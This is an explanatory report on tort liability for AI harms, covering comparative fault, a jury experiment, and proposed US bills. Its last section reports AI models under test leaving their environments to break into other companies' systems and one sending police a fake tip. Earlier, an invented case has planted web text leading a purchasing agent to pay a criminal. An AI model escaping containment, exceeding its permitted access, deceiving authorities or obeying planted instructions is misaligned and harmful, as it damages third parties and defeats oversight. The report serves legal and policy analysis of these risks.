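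How the threshold rules affect AI cases depends partly on whose fault counts towards the threshold. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares because employers are legally responsible for their staff, and the 64% total made the employer liable for all the damages. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, any blame jurors placed on the agent would go to whoever counted as its employer. With a rented model, that could be the business that gave the agent its task, and the developer would then be treated like a manufacturer.

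A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It covers only discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

A victim who expects a shortfall has reason to sue a company further up the supply chain that can pay. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying technology and helped to build it into the service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and the combination was defective.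 The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury divided fault between Character Technologies and Google. The ruling still matters to model suppliers because it let a claim survive dismissal against a firm with no direct role in running the service.

### When the victim is partly to blame

The couple in Florida had done nothing wrong, but different rules apply when victims are partly at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 20% at fault. Under pure comparative negligence, her award is reduced by 20%, so she can recover $80,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still applies, she would recover nothing even if she were only 1% at fault. Most states that take a middle position reduce awards the same way but bar a claim once the victim's fault reaches 50% or 51%. With a 50% bar, a victim who is 49% at fault recovers $51,000, while one who is 50% at fault recovers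 nothing.

These rules especially affect AI disputes between businesses, because the business that lost the money often chose the agent's settings. Jurors who know about a bar might also adjust their findings to avoid it. Best and Donohue (2012, cited in Nguyen and colleagues) compared real verdicts and found that juries in states with a 51% bar assigned victims more than 50% of the fault less often than juries in pure comparative states did. States differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the bar caused the difference.

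### Where the blame for an AI system goes

No verdict form has a line for the AI system, since it can't owe damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors do with the blame they would otherwise assign to it. In their preregistered online study, 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each judged two of four invented cases involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner tells an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes the records of a neighbour's shop that shares the server. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI tool, which later reproduces passages for strangers.

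Participants worked through both cases three times:

1. They divided fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned how their state would turn percentages into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed who would pay what. A third of them saw rules without thresholds, and the rest saw one rule with a threshold.

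About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, and a quarter of all individual judgments assigned it some blame. The share was close to 40% in the novel and server cases, where the AI company had contributed to the harm. One participant in the novel case first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the participant assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. This reduced the most the author could recover from $90,000 to $75,000. The company's share also fell, even though the AI system was its own product.

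How often this happened depends on the benchmark. If the AI company should absorb all of its system's blame, some of that blame went to the victim or user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). But that count includes participants who simply scaled up everyone's share in proportion, as courts often do when a party can't pay. If proportional scaling is the benchmark, the victim or user took on more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of bias, and those 26 judgments are roughly 7% of all the judgments in the study.

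Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was never told about one. Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the AI company's fault from 10% to 51%, citing a promise that was not in the case description. None of the participants whose judgments crossed a threshold mentioned the money.

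Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich defendant pay, and propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The evidence for the conclusion about jurors is weaker than it sounds. Under the rule that makes a majority-fault defendant pay everything, the estimated shift in the victim's favour was 6.8 percentage points, with a range from −1.3 to 14.9. A ten-point effect would fit those data and would matter in close cases. The participants also judged alone from a paragraph of text, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Joint and several liability would protect victims when a user can't pay, but it would not help in the 23 judgments where the extra blame went only to the victim.

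The study also leaves out how fault is split between two companies. Each case has a single AI company that both developed and ran the system, because the researchers expect firms in a supply chain to settle their shares by contract. A jury might divide fault between a developer and a business customer quite differently than between a large company and a restaurant owner.

### Whether a later percentage can guide earlier spending

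Juries assign fault long after a company decides what to spend on safety. Tesla sold the car in early 2019, the trial came in 2025, and the appeal was still open seven years after the crash. The 33% figure also doesn't show how much of the blame was for the missing road restriction and how much for the warnings. But companies can make that decision without knowing the result of each case, as long as they have an idea of their average share of fault and how much extra care would reduce it.

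In the numerical model, a developer that always bears a third of the harm spends only about £4,800 a year on care. The ideal is £9,000, at which expected harm is £20,000. At that level, with its share fixed at a third, the last pound spent on care would save the developer only 33p. It will spend that much only if a smaller share of the blame saves it the other 67p, which requires juries to cut its share by about 3.3 percentage points for each extra £1,000 of care.

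Juries are probably not so precise. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have. When the answers gave one party more reason for blame than another, that party received at least as much fault as the other 84% of the time. When two parties got identical answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the shares were shuffled at random. So jurors rank the parties fairly well but are inconsistent about how much fault each one gets. Some of this inconsistency would average out over many cases, which helps a large developer more than a small firm that may face only one trial. A company can reasonably expect a glaring omission to raise its share, but it has little reason to think that a modest improvement will lower it.

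Punitive damages matter more than the fault percentage in this case because they make up 82% of what Tesla owes. In the model, a developer that expected to bear 188% of every loss would spend about £12,700. That is too much, but its spending plus its half of the harm would cost £20,000 a year, which is closer to the ideal £19,000 than the £22,200 that results from a steady 33% share.

A company that expected to pay 188% every time might withdraw the product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes this argument, calling such liability an "innovation tax" on carmakers that add safety features. It also points out that these features can create risks of their own. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit it.

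Verdicts like this are uncommon, though the argument assumes otherwise. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Autopilot had played a part in more than a dozen American deaths before a litigated case ended in a significant finding of liability against Tesla. Many similar suits were dismissed or settled. If one harmful crash in ten led to a 188% award and the rest cost Tesla nothing, its average share would be 19% and the model's developer would spend about £3,300. Without punitive damages, Tesla's share in that one crash would be 33% and the developer would spend about £800. On those assumptions, the punitive award corrects only part of a shortfall.

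But large, rare awards improve safety only if they depend on how safe the product was, and Tesla disputes that this one did. It says the jury was reacting to claims that it had hidden the car's data, to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and to unrelated crashes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the victims, said in a podcast that the jurors awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, although the judge had found that Tesla did not withhold data in bad faith. If Cummings is right about the jurors, the award mainly gives companies a reason to preserve crash records, which helps later victims but doesn't make Autopilot safer.

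Few drivers could ever pay $86 million, and McGee was already risking his own life when he looked down, so a larger share of the fault would not have made him more careful.

Britain has a rule for self-driving cars that removes these percentages from the victim's claim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anybody's carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can pay less if the victim was careless, and it owes nothing to a person in charge of the car who caused the accident entirely by letting it drive itself when that was inappropriate. The rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so a 2019 Model S, which needs a driver's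 constant attention, wouldn't qualify. Fault still decides who finally bears the loss, but the insurer and the manufacturer argue over it, and both handle many such claims. Insurers also set premiums in advance, so a model that crashes often should cost more to insure from the next renewal, long before a court assigns percentages of fault.

### The £10,000 payment

In the invented case, a shop's purchasing agent followed instructions on a fraudulent marketplace page and sent £10,000 to a criminal. Suppose an American jury again puts 60% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the developer and 10% on the marketplace. The table assumes the court allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss, which many American courts would refuse.

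| Whose loss, and which state rule | Customer bears | Shop bears | Developer bears | Marketplace bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's, shop bankrupt, each defendant pays its own share | £6,000 | £0 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| The same, joint and several liability above 50% fault | £6,000 | £0 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| The same, missing share reallocated by fault | £0 | £0 | £7,500 | £2,500 |
| The same, full joint and several liability, customer collects from the developer | £0 | £0 | £9,000 | £1,000 |
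| Shop's, pure comparative negligence | £0 | £6,000 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Shop's, claim barred at 50% or 51% fault | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Shop's, contributory negligence | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |

The shop's claim could also depend on how jurors handle blame for the agent. Suppose they privately think the shop deserves 48%, the developer 24%, the marketplace 8% and the agent 20%. If they scale up the other three shares in proportion, they arrive at the 60%, 30% and 10% in the table, and the shop recovers nothing in a state with a 50% bar. If they add the agent's 20% to the developer's share instead, the shop stays at 48% and recovers £5,200, of which the developer pays £4,400.

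## Two American proposals that make the developer pay first

In the Tesla case, the jury put two thirds of the blame on a driver who could never have paid his share. Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would have victims seek compensation from the developer first and would keep the deployer out of most cases. One is a Senate bill that covers almost any AI system, and the other is a model bill for state legislatures that covers only catastrophes.

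### Developers and deployers under the AI LEAD Act

American courts have usually treated software as a service, which has made it hard to use product liability law against its makers (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced on 29 September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would declare AI systems to be products and let victims sue in federal court. Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Unlike the EU's product directive, the bill covers financial loss, so it could apply to stolen money.

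A victim can win damages from the developer on any of four grounds:

1. The developer designed the system carelessly.
2. It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system didn't match an express promise that the developer had made about it.
4. The system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse.

Under the bill, a claim for a dangerous defect succeeds even against a developer that took "all possible care". A victim alleging careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. It isn't clear whether this requirement also covers dangerous-defect claims, because the bill ties it to careless design but uses the wording of the dangerous-defect claim. Few victims could describe a safer neural network, so many claims could depend on how courts read the requirement. A complaint about warnings succeeds only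 if the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the system left its control, and it is hard to identify when a hosted model does so.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer in only two situations. The first is when it substantially modifies the system, meaning it makes a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected. Changes that only reduce risk don't count. The second is when it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse causes the harm.

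Under the bill, a deployer is not liable for carelessness alone. A hotel that leaves an agent's temperature limit switched off has neither modified the agent nor misused it on purpose, so it owes a scalded guest nothing. However, anyone who designs or codes an AI system for its own business counts as a developer, so a hotel that assembled its own agent could be liable for the missing limit as careless design. It could similarly become a manufacturer under the EU directive.

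### When the deployer stands in for the developer

If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed. If the developer is in court and able to pay any likely judgment, the court must dismiss the deployer on request, unless the deployer modified or misused the system.

Suppose a travel company rents an agent with a dangerous defect, and a customer loses $50,000 because of it. If the developer is solvent, the customer sues the developer and the travel company drops out of the case. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the travel company may have to pay her the $50,000 although it did nothing wrong. It can claim the money and its legal costs back from the developer, but this right to an indemnity will often be worth little, because the travel company pays only when the developer can't.

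The bill makes this situation less likely by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can accept lawsuits. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) praises the same rule in a later Senate draft that it otherwise opposes. Suing a Chinese developer that puts a model on the open internet currently requires a slow international procedure. However, the bill does not require the developer to keep money in the country to pay damages.

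A developer could also go bankrupt after the court has dismissed the deployer, and the bill has no procedure for bringing the deployer back. But the bill pauses the four-year time limit for claims while a case is running, so the victim could probably start a new case.

The clause on joint fault is oddly worded. Suppose a clinic retrains a chatbot for a use its developer couldn't have expected, and a patient loses $100,000. A court attributes 70% of the harm to the developer's poor warnings and 30% to the retraining. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $100,000 from either company. The bill makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, which seems to mean $70,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the clinic. On that reading, the words "jointly and severally" have no effect, because no one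 else owes the same portion.

The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the word "portion" and describes ordinary joint and several liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) does the same for a later draft with the same provisions. A court could reach that result by finding that each company caused the whole injury. The wording matters most if the clinic goes bankrupt, because the patient might then lose $30,000. If the developer goes bankrupt, the clinic can be held liable in its place.

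The bill also makes terms in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if they waive rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability, so reasonable limits would still be allowed. The ban doesn't mention indemnities, in which the deployer promises to cover the developer's damages. Such a promise doesn't change the victim's claim, but it makes the deployer pay, and courts could disagree about whether it limits the developer's liability.

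### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is narrower and stricter. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published this model bill in July 2026 for any state to adopt. It applies only when an AI model causes at least one of these:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
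- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries from separate events can add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so a chatbot that caused 100 suicides in a year would meet the threshold.

Only "frontier" developers are liable, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a threshold each state can change) and that control a general-purpose model capable of harm on this scale. They pay even if they were not careless and the model was not defective. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, they are jointly and severally liable, and their final shares depend on how much each contributed to the harm.

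Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second retrains it to be much better at hacking, and the retrained model causes $2 billion of damage. If a court finds that the first developer contributed 40% to the harm and the second 60%, they bear $800 million and $1.2 billion respectively. If a start-up below the threshold had done the retraining instead, the original developer would bear the full $2 billion under the bill.

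A developer that publishes its model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, is liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving the model or versions derived from it. Because the developer can't recall the files, this liability mainly affects what it builds and whether it publishes. A company that gives its model away also can't spread the cost through fees, so the rule would probably discourage some harmless releases along with dangerous ones.

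Deployers, distributors, cloud companies, users and universities owe nothing under the bill unless a frontier developer controls them, though they can still be liable under other laws. The bill goes further than the AI LEAD Act on contracts because it voids any promise by another company to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill.

### What still gives a deployer a reason to be careful

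*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a rule that leaves one party with nothing to lose encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. In the two-firm model, making the developer pay for everything raised the total cost from 38 to 119. The AI LEAD Act comes close to making the developer pay for everything when a dangerous defect combines with a deployer's missing safeguard and the developer is rich.

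A deployer has more reason to take care if its developer might fail. If it expects to pay in the developer's place one time in ten, it faces roughly the model's 90:10 split, where the total was 52.8. But a deployer can avoid that risk by renting from one of the largest developers, and then the bill gives it no reason to monitor its agent.

Buyers have a much better incentive to choose a safer model. For the half of the harm that starts in the model, a liable developer that spends 9 on safety expects to pay 10 in damages, so it must charge at least 19. One that spends nothing expects to pay 100, so it must charge at least 100. A shop that knows nothing about AI safety would still choose the safer model because it is cheaper. This largely solves the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in safety.

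Making the developer pay first fails if the careless developer can't pay its damages in full. If its assets cover only a quarter of each loss, it spends 4 on safety, pays 5 in damages and can charge 9, which undercuts the safer rival. The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule helps because the deployer would have to cover the other 15, raising its cost for the unsafe model to 24. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts the deployer even if the developer can't pay.

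Neither bill gives the deployer a reason to set permissions or watch its agent, but ordinary state law still might. The AI LEAD Act displaces state law only where the two conflict, and the institute's bill leaves other claims in place. Suppose state courts hold deployers to a standard of 9 and make a careless one pay half the loss. In the model, the deployer complies as long as courts would catch a violation more than about a third of the time. The total is then 38, the best possible, and the developer's price includes the harm that remains. That detection rate seems achievable when somebody sues, because a missing payment limit is easy to prove.

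The difficulty is that somebody has to sue the careless deployer. A customer who can collect her whole loss from a solvent developer has little reason to pay a lawyer to prove that the deployer was careless too. The AI LEAD Act gives a deployer held liable in the developer's place a claim against the developer, but it gives the developer no claim against a deployer that was merely careless, so the developer would need to find one in state law. In a catastrophe, by contrast, the victims' lawyers have good reason to sue everyone, especially if the damages exceed what the developer owns.

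The developer can also use its contracts to get deployers to take precautions. In Tsoy's analysis, a provider that is liable for accidents wants each downstream company to invest at least a minimum in safety. It could offer a discount to deployers that set payment limits, or refuse to serve those that don't. Neither bill forbids that. But a discount works only if the developer can check that the limits stay in place, and the usual remedy for a broken promise is to make the deployer pay for the consequences.

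The institute's bill removes much of that remedy. Suppose a power company lets an agent control its switches without human approval, against the developer's written instructions, and causes a regional blackout. The developer must compensate the victims and can't enforce the power company's promise to cover the cost. This rule protects small deployers from unfair terms, but also large companies that knowingly ignore a warning. The bill could ban such promises except for losses caused by the deployer's own carelessness, which would address the unfair terms without protecting those companies.

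Supporters answer that deployers are the wrong target. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". This argument, like Herbosch's, applies to flaws hidden in training but not to the shop's payment limit.

The Future of Life Institute's companion proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats deployers very differently. It covers smaller harms and makes deployers jointly liable for a defective model if their acts or omissions helped cause the harm. Courts would divide the loss partly by each company's contribution to the defect and its access to information about the model's risks. A shop that nobody had warned would therefore bear less than one that had read the developer's test results.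 This bill also voids promises to cover the developer's liability, but the ban does less to weaken deployers' incentive to be careful, because careless deployers can owe damages directly.

### Objections and prospects

Critics argue that a developer-first rule often picks the wrong party. Economists usually advise holding liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) doubts that this is the AI company when a user breaks financial law. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports making companies pay for physical harm caused by AI regardless of fault, but reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where either the developer or the adviser using it may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The purchasing agent resembles the financial and legal cases,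 since both companies could have prevented the theft.

Defence lawyers focus on the drafting. Lanphear, of the law firm Reed Smith, asks what a "defective condition" would mean in software, and how a court could tell which failures "ordinarily" result from a defect when a model's output depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's prompt. The second question matters because the AI LEAD Act lets courts infer a defect from failures of that kind. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a defect "at the time of sale" is hard to establish in a system that keeps learning. The firm also questions whether it is fair to apply the law to harm that happened before Congress passed it. Doing so would compensate victims, but it couldn't make anyone more careful because the conduct is already past.

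For catastrophes, the disagreement is over whether strict liability is right at all. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies do too much of a risky activity unless they pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for developers of general-purpose models. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the nuclear power industry, proposes making developers' liability strict and exclusive but capped, because insurers can then commit more money to the risk. A cap need not weaken incentives much, since a company can never pay more than it owns. The institute's bill has no cap and doesn't require insurance, so a loss far beyond the developer's assets would still leave victims unpaid.

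An Illinois proposal uses a similar threshold to limit developers' liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines "critical harm" to include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers that publish safety and transparency reports, provided they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met those conditions would not reduce its damages by taking further care.

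In June 2026, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still listed the AI LEAD Act's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as its last action, with five sponsors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included the bill's provisions in a much larger draft in March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Days later, by contrast, the White House published a framework that would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

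Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing proposals on AI liability. Not all of the newer bills make the developer pay first. One that Hawley introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy covers agents' operators as well as developers, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

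### The £10,000 payment

The AI LEAD Act is well suited to a claim against the developer in the invented case, where planted text led a shop's purchasing agent to send £10,000 to a criminal. The developer knew of the risk from its own tests, a warning might have led the shop to set a payment limit, and the danger isn't obvious to an ordinary shopkeeper. The shop's failure to set a limit was neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse.

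The shop's right to sue is less clear. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of those who may sue includes only government lawyers, individuals and groups of individuals. The list therefore covers a sole trader but not a company. The bill has no rule reducing awards to careless claimants, so a sole trader might recover the full £10,000 despite the missing limit. If the shop went bankrupt before delivering the equipment, its customer could sue the developer instead, provided she could show that the theft caused her loss.

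The institute's strict liability bill wouldn't apply to a loss this small. If the pound is worth $1.33, it would take about 75,000 such thefts in a year to pass the bill's $1 billion threshold, and even then a court might not count stolen money as property damage. The companion bill could apply if the state's product liability law covered purely financial loss, which many states' laws don't. That row of the table shows what each party would owe if the court held the shop twice as responsible as the developer. The marketplace owes nothing under any of the three bills, because it didn't build or run the agent.

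| Rule and facts | Customer bears | Shop bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, shop is a sole trader | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| AI LEAD Act, shop is a company and can't sue | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| AI LEAD Act, shop bankrupt, customer sues the developer | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt too | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Institute's strict liability bill | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
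| Institute's product liability bill, financial loss covered | £0 | £6,667 | £3,333 |

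## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and the bills that followed

The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill deal mainly with models that one company builds and another deploys. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Usually the developer was also running the model. Investigations, a lawsuit and two more bills in Congress followed.

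### Who was harmed and who paid

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts a large online repository of AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had contained the intrusion. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, deliberately without the safeguards it applies to its public products, and they had left the test environment to look for the answers. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

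Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. On 5 August, Meta announced that its model had breached another company during testing, the third such announcement in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta compared its case to the earlier ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and blamed the outside firm running the test. Other incidents, both older and newer, also came to light, including attacks on the software-sharing service RubyGems and on Australian government websites. By late September, companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

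Hugging Face did the first clean-up work itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, chose not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. By 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). It had offered help of some value, but of its own choosing: a joint investigation and access to its models to strengthen Hugging Face's defences.

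### One firm in both roles

In these cases, unlike that of the shop's purchasing agent, a court wouldn't have to divide the loss between a developer and a deployer, because OpenAI trained the models, set the task, chose the safeguards and ran the test environment. In the numerical model, a single firm that pays for all the harm keeps all the savings from better training and containment. It spends 9 on each, and the total cost is 38, the lowest possible.

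That result holds only if the firm pays. If victims collect in only one case out of ten, the firm spends about 2.2 on each kind of care and the total cost rises to 67.6. The model leaves out reputation, which also gives a firm a reason to be careful. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the controls on its infrastructure, although this slowed its research and no court had ordered it.

Meta's case again raises the question of how to divide the loss. According to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026), Meta's model reached the internet because of its evaluation partner's mistake, which Free Press Journal's *Meta AI Says Its Model Also Hacked Into Another Firm's Systems* (2026) describes as a misconfiguration on the tester's side. If Meta is right, the tester controlled the containment and Meta controlled the model's training. Meta also chose the tester,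 and could have checked its arrangements before handing over a model able to hack. American courts sometimes hold a company liable for a contractor's negligence when the work is inherently dangerous, and a hacking test might qualify. That would protect a victim if the tester couldn't pay.

### Why hacking law fits badly

Even when only one firm is to blame, it isn't necessarily liable. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but somebody must still have intended the access. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and although the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, an agent can't commit a crime or owe damages.

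Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said an agent might do something criminal by human standards, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point about criminal law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Ohm thinks hacking laws could be of limited use against harm by AI agents because they require proof of intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

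The same difficulty affects compensation. The 1986 act lets some victims sue, but only over conduct that breaks the act, and it excludes claims for negligently designed software. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm therefore suggested a new right to sue both developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Ohm also proposed strict liability for deaths and serious injuries from such attacks.

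Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, is testing a way around the intent problem. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's hacking law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another during the test and about 700 joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

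LASST claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", Lotz reports. A person is willfully blind if they believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled its safeguards and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It also argues that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI will probably answer that its staff knew of a risk but not that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. If the court requires knowledge of the access itself, evidence about missing safeguards may not be enough.

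Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing, because it isn't a party and LASST isn't asking for damages, which California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide anyway. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission. Breaking the order could put OpenAI in contempt of court, so the order would increase the company's legal risk from another break-in.

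### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, takes a similar view. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, Eastland reports. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House commitment to develop their technology safely, which Trump called "morally binding". The commitment gives a company such as Hugging Face no obvious claim for damages.

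Ten days later, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The task force didn't specify what would happen to companies that didn't comply.

There is a good economic argument for liability over rules. A developer knows far more than a regulator about what its safeguards cost and how well they work. If it pays for all the harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge, and no official has to decide how much it should spend on them. But the argument works only if the law makes the developer pay. Ben Hayum of the Center for New American Security, a think tank, says it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions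 they give.

Ohm is more optimistic than Weil about the civil courts. He told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable. The break-ins during testing fit his view fairly well. A company that measures a model's hacking ability can hardly argue that it couldn't foresee hacking, so a victim has a strong case that the company should have contained the test better. But if the victim has only spent money on investigators and staff time, many American courts would treat that as purely financial loss and might reject a negligence claim.

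In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is the right framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Reasonable care can't remove it in the numerical model, and under negligence the victims bear the remaining harm, even though they had no say in whether the test took place.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on the law to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, broke into Hugging Face.

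Under AB 316, the victim must still prove every part of the claim. OpenAI can still argue that nobody on its staff knew about the access, because LASST's claim requires knowledge. The statute also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a developer and a deployer are both at fault, California's ordinary rules make them jointly and severally liable for the victim's financial losses, but each owes only its own share of harms such as pain and distress.

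Blaming the AI can also affect how fault is divided when no one raises it as a formal defence. In the online jury experiment described earlier, some of the blame that participants first put on an AI system later moved to users and victims. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) criticises the word "rogue", arguing that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may overlook how the company designed the test and what its managers decided, and so help the company defend itself. The warning is relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states are investigating.

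### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to Hawley's news release, which Targeted News Service republished in part, the bill would hold "AI agent operators and developers" liable for hacking incidents ("operators" here means deployers). It would amend the 1986 act to add civil and criminal liability, with different tests for operators and developers. The fullest description is in a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

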